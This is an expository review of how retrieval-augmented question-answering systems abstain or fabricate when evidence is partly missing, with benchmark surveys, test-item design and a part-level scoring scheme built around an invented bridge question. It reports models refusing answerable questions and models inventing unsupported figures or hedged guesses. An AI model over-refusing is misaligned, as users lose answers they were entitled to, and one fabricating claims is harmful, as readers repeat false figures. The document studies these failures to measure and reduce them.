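# Abstention and fabrication in retrieval-augmented question answering: answering what the evidence supports and reporting what it does not

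## What a system can do when part of the evidence is missing

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a collection of documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. RAG exists because a language model on its own has no information from after its training data and is unreliable on obscure or local matters, where it tends to make up plausible answers. A council that wants an assistant for its residents can give an existing model the relevant pages of its minutes and budgets when somebody asks a question, instead of training a model on them.

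*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of RAG systems, describes the classic design. The search component converts the question and each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. It picks the few passages closest to the question, and the language model uses them to write an answer. The search runs only once, before the model starts writing. If the question is vague, or the answer depends on two documents that have little in common, the passage that matters may never be retrieved, and the model cannot start another search to find it.

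A search agent is a language model that runs its own searches. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes a loop in which the model identifies what information is missing, writes a query, reads the retrieved passages, and repeats these steps until it judges that it has enough to answer. For example, to find out where a bridge's designer trained, an agent can look up the designer's name and use it in a second query, while a single retrieval step has to find both facts using the words of the original question. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) identifies this ability to judge results and revise the query as the main difference from traditional RAG. An agent can therefore fill some gaps in the evidence, but its number of steps is limited, and more searching can't find a document that doesn't exist.

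Incomplete retrieval is common when a question draws on more than one document. *The RAT* (2026), a statistical model for evaluating RAG, sorts retrieval into failure, partial success (some of the relevant documents) and success (all of them). Partial success cannot occur on Natural Questions, a standard test set in which every question has exactly one relevant document, but it accounted for up to 56.47% of cases where questions had several. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different documents, models abstained less and answered correctly more often with each step from failure to partial success to success.

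### The bridge question

Take an invented case. A resident asks a council's assistant when the new bridge opens, what it cost to build, and what its upkeep will cost each year. The search returns two council papers. A committee minute has the opening date, 3 May, and the final construction account has the total, £14.2 million. Neither contains an annual upkeep cost. The question thus has two covered parts, which the evidence supports, and one uncovered part. The assistant might respond in any of these ways:

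| Kind of response | What the resident reads |
|---|---|
| Invented figure | The bridge opens on 3 May. It cost £14.2 million to build and will cost £180,000 a year to maintain. |
| Refusal of the whole question | The available documents do not contain enough information to answer this question. |
| Two answers and a gap report | The bridge opens on 3 May and cost £14.2 million to build. The papers retrieved do not give an annual upkeep cost. |
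| Two answers and silence | The bridge opens on 3 May and cost £14.2 million to build. |
| Two answers and a hedged guess | The bridge opens on 3 May and cost £14.2 million to build. Annual upkeep is not stated, but is probably about £200,000. |

The invented figure is a fabrication, a definite claim that the evidence does not support. The two correct claims beside it make it worse because they make it more believable. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) opens with a similar case, in which a student asks an admissions assistant about an overseas degree, an English test score and a grade average, but the reference material covers only the first two. When an assistant mixes sourced and unsourced sentences, the reader cannot tell them apart.

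Refusing the whole question avoids fabrication but also withholds two facts that the assistant had, so it is an over-refusal for those two parts. The next two responses are both partial answers. Mohammadi's rules treat them alike, because silence, deferral and "I don't know" all make no claim and so count as withholding. This works for counting fabrications but is less useful for design. If the assistant skips the third question without saying so, a resident skimming the reply may not notice, and one who does notice cannot tell whether the assistant looked for an answer. A scoring rule can give extra credit for reporting the gap.

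Under Mohammadi's rules, the hedged guess still counts as a claim, even if it looks modest, and the resident will repeat the £200,000 figure to the neighbours.

Users do not necessarily prefer a refusal to a false answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 responses each, made up of correct answers, deliberately generated false ones and, in four of the five groups, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers, less satisfied with the false ones and least satisfied with the refusals, although they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason for the refusal (too little information, or conflicting information) raised satisfaction when refusals were rare and made no difference when they were frequent. Participants did not rate a system's other answers as more accurate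 when it sometimes refused. All the refusals were of whole questions, so the result counts against the second response in the table. The experiment did not test how people would react to a gap report that follows two useful answers.

### What state the evidence is in

To decide whether the papers cover the bridge's opening date, a system needs a firmer test than whether they are about the bridge. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say that a question Q and a context C have sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. Applying this test does not require knowing the true answer. The reader may combine facts in the context but may not add links that it lacks. For example, a context that gives only the birthplace of Bob's mother is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also says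 that his mother is Alice and that Alice had all her children in New York.

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing the answer. If the question is how much bridge maintenance costs each year, a council paper that sets out the inspection timetable is highly relevant but doesn't give the cost. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) deliberately built test cases whose passages overlap heavily with the question but lack the fact needed to answer it. A system that checks only whether its passages are on the subject can't distinguish these cases from ones where the passages contain the answer.

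"Partial evidence" can mean two things. In *SURE-RAG*, it means that a chain of facts leading to one answer is missing a link, so no answer is justified and the correct label is "insufficient". In the bridge question, it means that evidence is missing for one of three separate answers, and the other two can still be given. Joren and colleagues use a yes-or-no label that counts incomplete information as insufficient. The bridge question as a whole would be labelled insufficient, and a system that abstained on that label would refuse all three parts. Applying the same test to each part gives sufficient, sufficient, insufficient, which is a reason to score the parts separately.

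Suppose that the construction account contains a typing error and puts the cost at £41.2 million. The context still passes the test of sufficiency, which deliberately allows for a context that holds a wrong answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, studied this case by replacing the right answer in a passage with a wrong one of the same type (the singer Tami Lynn became Anne Archer) and placing the passage among four others that did not contain the answer. The models were small, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and were told explicitly to abstain if the context was not enough. They answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when it was misleading, and 63% of those misled answers repeated the planted name.

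Nothing in the other four passages contradicted the false one, so the models could detect it only from their own memory. When Setiawan added a step that checked the answer against that memory, the rate fell to 13.3%, but the step also discarded many correct answers. Larger models may do better, but an instruction to report missing evidence does not protect against a false source.

Conflicting evidence is a different case because the disagreement is visible in the passages themselves. Setiawan cites an estimate by Liu and colleagues that roughly a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. Joren and colleagues class contradictory context as insufficient, as do Qiu and colleagues when nothing resolves the conflict. If one paper gives £14.2 million and another £15.9 million, a reply with both figures and their sources is more useful to the resident than a bare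 abstention.

### Unanswerable here, or unanswerable anywhere

A question may be unanswerable from the retrieved papers or from any document. The papers retrieved don't give the bridge's upkeep cost, though somebody in the highways department probably has a figure. No document can tell us what the bridge will actually have cost to maintain by 2060. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets for testing whether models decline when they should. Their "underspecified context" questions would become answerable if the context contained more, but no addition would make their "answer unknown" questions answerable. In *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) define the first kind relative to a particular collection. They use "out-of-database" for requests that are close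 to the collection's subject but have no answer in it.

Sometimes the problem is in the question, and reporting missing evidence is the wrong response. Peng and colleagues give the example "Is a pet allowed?", which doesn't say where, so the system needs to ask the user which place they mean. Peng and colleagues also include requests that rest on a false assumption, such as one about a Disney resort in Georgia. In these cases the system needs to correct the assumption.

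Papers use similar terms for different kinds of unanswerable questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses "epistemic unknowability" for questions that nobody can settle, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses "epistemic unanswerability" for questions that may have a correct answer, but not one that the supplied paragraph determines. Comparing results therefore requires checking how the researchers made the questions unanswerable, rather than relying on the label.

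The two senses call for different replies, since a resident can ask for a figure that exists elsewhere. They also limit what a gap report may claim. After a single retrieval step, the model has seen only a handful of passages from the collection. It can truthfully say "The papers retrieved do not give an annual upkeep cost", but "The council has not published an upkeep cost" would have no more support than an invented figure. *RAGTruth* (2024), a corpus of RAG outputs with the hallucinations marked, records a similar mistake, in which the answer treats a missing value in the source data as a "no". The corpus labels this as baseless information.

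### True answers that the documents do not contain

If the model correctly states the real upkeep figure, remembered from training, the claim is still unsupported by the stricter standards. *RAGTruth* labels information that is absent from the reference as hallucination even if it may be true, such as the name of a local officer. It adds a separate "implicit_true" mark for applications that need a more lenient rule. The document-grounding test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) instructs models to respond only from the supplied document, and Mohammadi counts an added claim as unsupported even when it is true.

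The strictness makes sense because the resident cannot check a figure that has no source, and the council may have revised its budget since the model's training ended. In admissions or immigration advice, as Mohammadi notes, a remembered figure may also be wrong for the particular person's case. And a grader who gives marks when an unsourced figure happens to be right encourages the model to keep supplying unsourced figures, including wrong ones.

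Joren and colleagues set a looser standard. Ideally, a model answers correctly whenever the context and what it already knows are together enough, and abstains otherwise. They found that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some of those answers were guesses, since a guess at a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. Others combined the context with memory. For example, the context listed a film's actresses, and the model recalled which of them had played a role in a television series. A rule against using memory would lose such answers, and no rule can exclude memory altogether. In an example from *Sufficient Context*, Ali lives in Paris, and the context mentions a train to Marseille. This shows that he lives in Paris, France, rather than Paris, Texas, but only to a reader with some outside knowledge.

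Users' expectations depend on what the service has promised. Someone who asks a general assistant what a bridge bearing does will welcome an answer from the model's memory, but someone who asks a council's own assistant about public money expects the council's figures, so the strict rule suits that service better. A mixed service can allow both if it marks which statements come from memory. The test must then apply the same rule, or it will penalise the model for following its instructions.

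Weak evidence suggests that models answer from memory without being prompted to. *MemoReason* (2026) compared questions about factual documents with matching questions about fictitious ones. Answers without enough evidence seemed more common for the factual documents, where the models had something to remember, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the effect is real, tests built on made-up places and people will overstate how reliably models abstain when evidence is missing.

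### Abstention and safety refusal

Researchers use "abstention" for several behaviours, and *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the standard survey, uses it for nearly all of them. It defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and considers whether the query is answerable, whether the model is confident in its response, and whether the query and response accord with human values. A system designer scores each of these between 0 and 1, as *a*(x), *c*(x, y) and *h*(x, y) for a query x and a response y. If any score is 0, the refusal function *r*(x, y) equals 1 and the system abstains fully. If all three are 1, *r* is 0 and the system answers. For other scores, the designer chooses how to combine them.

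The upkeep question fails on *a*, as the papers do not contain the answer. A question about where to place explosives under the bridge fails on *h*, and would do so even if an engineering report in the collection answered it. Both give *r* = 1, but better documents would make the first question answerable and should not change the refusal of the second. When judging a RAG system, it is better to keep "abstention" for answers withheld because knowledge or evidence is lacking, and to count safety refusals separately. Mohammadi does so because a model that refuses more would otherwise look more careful. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise leave out refusals based on policy, safety or copyright. The two are easy to confuse in practice. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a Disney chatbot that turns down a request for help with financial crime may be doing so only because its database has nothing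 on the subject.

The survey's term "partial abstention" can cause a worse confusion, with a partial answer. Wen and colleagues illustrate the term with a self-contradictory response, in which the model declines to answer and then offers a guess, like the hedged guess about upkeep. A partial answer deals with the parts the evidence covers and makes no claim about the rest. *AbstentionBench* departs from ordinary usage in a different way, by defining abstention to include responses that answer only certain aspects of a question. Under that definition, an assistant that gave the resident the opening date, the building cost and an honest gap report would count as having abstained.

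## Writing test questions whose answers are known to be missing

To test how an assistant behaves when the upkeep cost is missing, a tester must be sure that it is missing. This requires ruling out every passage in the collection, whereas a single passage can prove that a question has an answer. Ready-made test sets such as AbstentionBench don't solve this problem, because they cannot cover the gaps in a particular council's papers. Researchers therefore either write questions that the documents don't answer or remove the answers from the documents, and both methods introduce errors.

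### Questions written to look answerable

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The researchers paid crowdworkers to write, for each paragraph, up to five questions that it could not answer. Each question had to be about the paragraph's subject, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed whaling treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, and a careless reader would give the name of the Act.

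The workers wrote 53,775 such questions. The best system scored 66.3 on the F1 scale, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, while people scored 89.5 and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. Unanswerable questions made by software were much easier. On the development set, the same system scored 67.6 with the human-written questions, 83.0 when software paired ordinary questions with the wrong paragraph of the same article, and 89.6 when it swapped names, numbers and antonyms. About half of all wrong answers to the human-written questions were the exact decoy the worker had in mind. Those systems are long obsolete, but including a decoy of the right type is still worthwhile.

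SQuAD 2.0 labels a question unanswerable if one paragraph does not answer it. This is too weak for RAG, where a test has to establish that the answer is nowhere in the collection. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, annotated 800 unanswerable questions from two datasets in six languages. One of their categories was plain factual questions whose answers were on the web but not in the article supplied.

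### Questions synthesised for a given collection

UAEval4RAG, a framework by Peng and colleagues, generates unanswerable requests for any collection the user supplies. Its six categories are out-of-database requests, underspecified requests, false assumptions, nonsense, unsafe requests and requests for a format the system can't produce, such as a photo from a text-only assistant.

For an out-of-database request, the software extracts key phrases from the collection, finds recent news articles about them, and has a language model write a question and answer from each article. It then searches the collection with the question and keeps the question only if a model finds no answer in the retrieved passages. For the other categories, a model reads a random passage, writes a request of the required kind and explains why the request fits, and the software checks the result with a second prompt.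 Three authors reviewed 100 requests for each of two datasets and accepted 92% of them.

The framework scores responses with two ratios. The unanswered ratio is the share of these requests that the system declines, and the acceptable ratio is the share that get a response suited to the request's category. For example, a clarifying question is acceptable when a request is underspecified, but when a user asks for a photo, the system should say that it cannot provide one. A judge model labels the responses. Peng and colleagues tried three judge models, whose acceptability labels matched human labels 81–84% of the time.

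Peng and colleagues compared 27 combinations of search components, and no combination was best on every dataset. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, one of the setups with the highest correctness on answerable questions (88.4%) had the lowest acceptable ratio (49.0%). The wording of the final prompt mattered more than the search components:

| Prompt | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: acceptable | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: acceptable |
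|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.0% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| Restrictive | 88.4% | 84.3% | 44.0% | 85.8% |
| More restrictive | 74.8% | 83.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% |

The restrictive prompt did not hurt performance on TriviaQA. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, the most restrictive prompt raised acceptability by two more points but eliminated most of the correct answers. Someone who tuned the prompt on unanswerable questions alone would have chosen it without seeing that loss.

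The overall acceptable ratio also depends on the mix of request categories. On TriviaQA, three models from 2024 responded acceptably to 77–95% of out-of-database requests but only 17–34% of underspecified ones. A builder mainly worried about missing evidence should look at the out-of-database figure separately.

### Altered documents

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) starts from a question and passages that answer it, and alters the question or the text until the answer no longer follows. It uses 176 alterations in six categories: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail (a question about a city's average income when the text gives two people's salaries), and requests for opinions or predictions that facts cannot settle. Each category has three intensities. The model should refuse at medium and high intensity, but a competent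 reader can still answer at low intensity, so the low-intensity items test whether a model refuses too readily.

Four language models made the alterations, and an item was kept only if all four approved it. A single checker would have been unreliable, since models approved 91.0% of their own items on the single-document set but 82.1% of other models' items, and some pairs of checkers agreed barely more often than chance. A human expert then reviewed 180 items from each of the two finished sets and approved 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the multi-document ones.

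Muhamed and colleagues tested over 30 models. The best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with single documents and 47.4% with several. These figures understate how often models noticed a problem, because a refusal counted only if the model also named the right category. On the single-document set, models labeled a wrong level of detail "missing information" 82% of the time. The scoring rule counts this as a mistake, but it would do a resident little harm. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable questions.

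For missing information, models on average answered anyway in 11.5% of single-document cases and 56.9% of multi-document cases. Some of that difference may come from the test items, since a fact removed by altering one document can still appear in another.

An altered item also keeps any fault in the original. The paper's example starts with a supposedly clear question about when the East India Company took control of India. The passage says that the company "gained a foothold in India in 1611", and the answer key gives 1611. Gaining a foothold is not the same as taking control, so the question was arguably unanswerable before anyone altered it.

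### Chains with a missing link

A multi-hop question needs several facts in sequence, and a model can sometimes get the answer without connecting them. If the council's papers mention only one university, a model asked where the bridge's designer trained can name it without finding out who the designer was. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, tried to generate questions that don't allow this. They call them CRUMQs and make them in five steps:

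1. A model extracts topics from the collection's existing user requests and the documents that answer them.
2. The software collects recent news and research articles on each topic from outside the collection.
3. It forms groups of two to six passages, at least one of them from outside, and a model writes questions that draw on several passages in a group. If all the passages are external, the question is "fully unanswerable". If some come from the collection, it is "partially unanswerable".
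4. The software retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the collection, and a model confirms that they do not answer the question.
5. A model works through each question with all the documents available. The software drops questions with the wrong number of steps and those that score badly on criteria such as whether the passages are necessary and the answer is unique.

This produced 3,048 questions over two collections. To measure shortcuts, Liu and colleagues compared models' normal scores with their scores on a probe that can be solved without connecting the facts. Such shortcuts could account for up to 96.7% of performance on MultiHop-RAG, an older test, but at most 23.6% on CRUMQs. RAG systems that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-4o to generate answers responded acceptably to 23–28% of CRUMQs and 28–67% of UAEval4RAG's out-of-database questions.

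The same systems also gave the correct answer to 12–19% of the CRUMQs and 26–39% of the UAEval4RAG questions without access to the outside articles. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' memory. A check of only ten retrieved passages could also have missed an answer elsewhere in the collection. Either way, a correct answer to a supposedly unanswerable question is a reason to inspect the question.

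How often a model correctly refuses a multi-step question also depends on where the defect falls. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 889 questions with a defect at the beginning, middle or end of a chain of two to five steps. The defects are unknown answers, false premises and missing details, which no extra document would fix. All ten models did best when the defect came last. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, refused for the right reason on 55.4% of those items, but on only 31.2% of items with the defect in the middle and 29.6% with it at the start. The plausible steps after an early defect seem to lead the model to continue despite it. A test whose defects all come at the end of the chain would therefore make a system look more careful than it is.

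### One fact left out

A simpler method is to hide one fact and ask about it. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) presents KnowOrNot, an open-source library that does this for any set of text documents. A language model splits the documents into single facts and writes one question and answer for each. Filters then discard pairs that are too close to another pair in wording or meaning. To test a question, the software removes that question's pair and gives the model being tested either all the remaining pairs or the five most similar. If the pairs are distinct, the right response is always to abstain, so nobody has to label the questions by hand.

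Foo and colleagues used the library to build PolicyBench, a set of 331 questions on Singapore's immigration services, pensions, health insurance and driving rules, and tested GPT-4o on it. With an ordinary prompt and no documents, the model abstained on 1.8% of questions. When given the five most similar pairs and told to rely strictly on the context, it abstained on 60.7%. Only 33.1% of the answers it gave were at least partly correct, so roughly a quarter of all questions received a mostly wrong answer under the best of these settings. Abstention was highest for driving rules, at over 80%, followed by health insurance at 75%. But the health insurance set has only 29 questions, so chance could move its rate by about 16 points either way.

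The filters compare pairs one at a time, so they could miss an answer that follows from two other facts together. This was probably rare. When the model was given all the remaining pairs with the same strict prompt, it abstained less often (49.2%), but only a quarter of its answers were at least partly correct.

The more serious weakness is that the main results cover only questions whose fact had been removed, so a system that refused every question would score 100%. The tester can easily fix this by putting the fact back and asking again.

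### Gaps that nobody planted

Gaps created for a test may be tidier than those that occur naturally. *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah, 2025) uses World Bank statistics, which lack many values for particular countries and years. Software generates the questions by filling 20 templates with countries, years and indicators. One question, for example, asks which country in Western Europe had the highest secondary school enrolment in 2017. The software also computes which values each question needs, so it can label whether any are missing without a human or a judge model.

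The study distinguishes full data, missing data and "partial data availability", in which some values are absent but a calculation is still possible, such as a regional average with a few countries missing. It did not test the partial case. Its reported accuracies are for questions with full data and range from 28% to 86%, depending on the model and prompt. The study therefore offers a way to find gaps that occur naturally in data, but it does not show how models handle them.

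Ferguson and colleagues count partial cases as answerable, but whether a partial answer is useful depends on the question. An average over 17 of 19 countries may be useful if the answer states that two are missing. A regional total that omits two countries is too low, and if the question asks which country has the highest value, the correct answer may be one of the missing two. The answer key for such a question should state what the available values support and which values are absent.

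### How test items go wrong

**The answer is still available.** UAEval4RAG and CRUMQs check only the passages that a search returns, so a poor search can lead them to label an answerable question unanswerable. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger check. It starts with a question already verified as answerable and makes one controlled change, for instance to the entity, property or time the question asks about. The new question is kept only if one model confirms that the collection does not support it and another tries and fails to answer it from the collection. Even a careful search cannot prove that an answer is missing. *MARO* (2026), a test on Korean policy reports, gives a reason and a note of the search for each of its ten unanswerable questions, and states that the notes support the label without proving it.

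The answer may also be in the model's memory. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions whose required evidence was incomplete. Models still answered 35–71% of these questions correctly on collections of prominent documents, but none on PubLayNet, a collection of pages from biomedical articles. Asking the model each question without any documents will identify most of the questions it can answer from memory.

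**Some questions labeled unanswerable have answers.** Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their unanswerable questions and found that 7 had answers. The manual audit of HopRefusalBench rejected 9 of 89 items, and the audits of UAEval4RAG and RefusalBench rejected between 7% and 12%. If a tenth of the items marked unanswerable have answers, a perfect system scores 90% on the set, and a system that scores 97% is refusing questions it should answer. Differences of a few points between high scores on such a test therefore mean little.

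**Unintended cues can reveal that the answer is missing.** *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) points out that all 97 unanswerable questions in one SemEval-2026 competition task came with no passages. A program could get a perfect score on them by saying "I don't know" whenever the context was empty. Subtler cues can be nearly as bad. Qiu and colleagues made a pilot test from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, by removing or replacing the evidence. A classifier using only text length scored 1.21 times as high as their method, and one using only word overlap scored 1.41 times as high. They kept the pilot only as a warning and built their main test so that the same question and answer appear with both complete and degraded evidence. A sound checker should then give a lower confidence score when the evidence is degraded.

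**The unanswerable questions have no answerable counterparts.** If the two kinds of question differ in subject or style, a tester cannot tell whether a model responded to the missing evidence or to that difference. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of assistants that read charts and screenshots, pairs 100 answerable questions with 100 counterparts that keep the topic, cues and answer format but lack the evidence. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) creates pairs with less work, by removing the supporting passages from each of 54 answerable questions. But if nothing replaces those passages, the shorter context may itself signal that the question is unanswerable.

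### Test items from the bridge question

The bridge question has three parts, like the questions in Mohammadi's pilot, and a tester can turn it into a small set of matched items. In the first version, the documents answer all three parts. The committee minute and the construction account already cover the first two, so the tester adds an invented maintenance plan that puts upkeep at £165,000 a year to answer the third. Each later version changes as little as possible.

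| Version | Change to the papers | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | Opening date, building cost, and upkeep of £165,000 a year |
| Plain gap | An inspection timetable of similar length replaces the upkeep sentence | Opening date, building cost, and a report that the papers give no upkeep cost |
| Tempting inference | The plan instead sets aside £900,000 over five years for all the council's bridges | The same as for the plain gap |
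| Its answerable twin | The plan sets aside £900,000 over five years for the new bridge alone | Opening date, building cost, and budgeted upkeep averaging £180,000 a year |

In the tempting version, dividing £900,000 by five gives £180,000, a believable figure of the right type, but the papers don't support it for this bridge. In the twin, which differs by only a few words, the same division is correct. Using both versions catches models that always divide as well as models that never do.

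To test a gap in the middle, the tester needs a question that depends on a chain of facts, such as "Where did the lead designer of the new bridge train?" In the complete version, the minute names the design firm, the firm's project list names Anna Reid as lead designer, and a staff profile says that Reid trained in Leeds. A second profile describes a colleague who trained in Bath, so the papers contain more than one possible answer. The gap version replaces the line about Reid in the project list with a line about the bridge's length. The correct response is to name the firm and report that the papers do not identify the lead designer. In the gap version, "Leeds" is a fabrication, even though it is correct in the complete version.

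An item that looks defective but is not is also useful. For example, the minutes of one meeting could give the opening date as 26 April, and later minutes could move it to 3 May. The answer is 3 May, and a system that refuses because the dates differ is too cautious.

The tester then has to check that the gaps are real. The £165,000 might still appear in an appendix as £13,750 a month, or in a table of all bridges, so searching for the exact figure is not enough. A strong model should try to answer each gap version from the whole collection, and a person should read what it finds and record the search. If the system under test is a search agent, the tester must also delete the original passage from the search index. When the papers come from a real council, the tester should ask every question once without documents and drop any question the model answers correctly from memory.

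The tester next checks for cues by comparing the gap versions with their twins on length, number of passages and word overlap with the question, and rewrites them if a simple rule separates the two groups. Finally, two people who have not seen the intended labels mark each part as covered or uncovered. They should discuss disagreements, drop any item they cannot settle, and publish the error rate with the results. If the tester uses some items to adjust the prompt, all versions of a question should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a prompt could be tuned on the complete version of a question and then tested on its gap version, which would not be an independent test.

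## Scoring each part of a question separately

Most tests give a whole reply one grade, which works badly for questions like the one about the bridge. *ATLAS* (2025), a set of hard science questions, marks an answer with several parts incorrect if any part is wrong, and invalid if it explicitly states an inability to answer. That is reasonable when every question has a full answer. On the bridge question, a reply with one invented figure would get the same grade as a reply with three, and a reply that honestly reported what was missing could lose credit for its two correct answers.

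Some tests, such as that of Kirichenko and colleagues, give each response a single yes-or-no verdict on whether the system abstained. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the bridge problem because annotators marked some of the questions in its 110 conversations "partially answerable". But each reply still gets one score. A judge model first decides whether the reply is an "I don't know". If so, it scores 1 on an unanswerable question and 0 on any other. A reply that answers at least partly scores 0 on an unanswerable question and otherwise gets a general quality score. A low score on a partially answerable question could therefore result from an invented figure, a missing answer or unusual wording.

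An all-or-nothing score can discard a lot of information. In *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), web agents fill in tables of facts, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced a fully correct table in only 16% of 228 tasks. In another 66%, it had essentially the right rows but at least one wrong cell. An all-or-nothing score treats those tables the same as the 18% where the rows themselves were wrong. For this reason, *WideSearch* (2025) reports separate scores for rows and cells alongside its all-or-nothing score.

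By 2024, it was clear that question answering needed something similar. *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation* (2024) treated answerability as yes-or-no, but noted that a realistic scale would require labels for the separate aspects of an answer, which no known information-seeking dataset had.

### From question to rates

Part-level scoring takes four steps:

1. Split the question into parts.
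2. Label each part covered or uncovered, by reading the evidence.
3. Give each part of the reply a verdict.
4. Compute error rates separately for covered and uncovered parts.

The prompt in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) has sensible rules for the first step. Each part must make sense by itself, no two parts may overlap, and together the parts must make up the original question. A question with a single focus stays whole.

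The labels in the second step should not depend on what any model answers. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) used labels that did. They split 4,500 questions into about 35,000 sub-questions and had three models answer each one from the evidence alone, from evidence and memory, and from memory alone. They then sorted the sub-questions by comparing the answers. On the medical questions, the rate of "evidence failure", meaning that retrieval found nothing relevant, was 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 0.1% for Llama 3 8B. All three models had the same sub-questions and search component, so the category must partly measure how the models behave. The same doubt applies to the main finding, that models "overrode" relevant evidence on 28.4% of the medical sub-questions. A sub-question is counted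 this way when the evidence-only answer fails and an answer that may use memory succeeds, which can also happen because the passages lacked the fact.

For the third step, Mohammadi uses six verdicts:

| Verdict | Evidence | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Covered | Answers from the material only |
| Answer plus claim | Covered | Answers, but adds an unsupported claim about that part |
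| Unnecessary withholding | Covered | Does not answer |
| Correct withholding | Uncovered | Makes no claim |
| Unsupported claim | Uncovered | Makes a claim |
| Refusal | Either | Declines on safety or policy grounds |

Let C be the number of covered parts and U the number of uncovered parts, after setting refusals aside. The rates are then:

- Unsupported-claim rate = unsupported claims / U
- Answer-plus-claim rate = answers with an added claim / C
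- Unnecessary-withholding rate = unnecessary withholdings / C
- Boundary accuracy = (correct answers + correct withholdings) / (C + U)
- Refusal rate = refusals / all parts, including the refused ones

Here are the five replies to the bridge question under these rules.

| Reply | Opening date | Building cost | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | Correct answer | Correct answer | Unsupported claim |
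| Refusal of the whole question | Unnecessary withholding | Unnecessary withholding | Correct withholding |
| Two answers and a gap report | Correct answer | Correct answer | Correct withholding |
| Two answers and silence | Correct answer | Correct answer | Correct withholding |
| Two answers and a hedged guess | Correct answer | Correct answer | Unsupported claim |

The reply that declines the whole question does so because evidence is missing, not for safety reasons, so it does not get the "refusal" verdict. Across the five replies, the unsupported-claim rate is 2 out of 5 (40%), the unnecessary-withholding rate is 2 out of 10 (20%) and boundary accuracy is 11 out of 15 (73%). None of the replies gets "answer plus claim", but one that said the bridge "cost £14.2 million to build, within budget" would, because neither council paper mentions the budget.

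### Mohammadi's pilot

Mohammadi tried the method in November 2026 on five three-part questions about UK immigration, international education and software tools. One is about tuition fees, living costs and part-time work for a master's student. Each question came with six packages of reference material. Three packages each covered a single part, one covered parts one and two, one covered parts one and three, and one covered all three. That makes 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. The pilot did not test any case in which only part one was uncovered.

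The partial packages were meant to contain a trap, which is a tempting conclusion about a part of the question that the package doesn't cover. For example, one package states that visa holders pay a health surcharge and that their dependants have the same entitlement to NHS care as they do, but not what the surcharge pays for. A careless reader would conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

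The pilot tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each model answered every case five times, which gave 150 responses and 450 parts per run. Mohammadi repeated the questions because temperature 0, a setting that makes a model's output less random, had not made the results stable. For one case, nine of ten earlier runs agreed, but all three new runs six days later gave the opposite answer.

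In the default runs, the models got the material with no instructions on how to use it. In the "grounded" runs, the prompt also included a short instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover part of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 also served as the judge.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5, default | Claude Haiku 4.5, grounded | Llama 3.1 8B, default | Llama 3.1 8B, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
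| Unsupported claims | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Answers plus claims | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Unnecessary withholding | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| Boundary accuracy | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |
| Refusals | 1% | 0% | 12% | 2% |

Without the instruction, both models filled most of the gaps from memory. The instruction almost eliminated this. It had no visible downside for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Llama 3.1 8B began to withhold some answers that it had. The default figures therefore show how the models behaved when they weren't told how to use the material, and are little evidence of whether they could leave gaps unfilled. How well such an instruction works when the evidence is misleading is a separate question.

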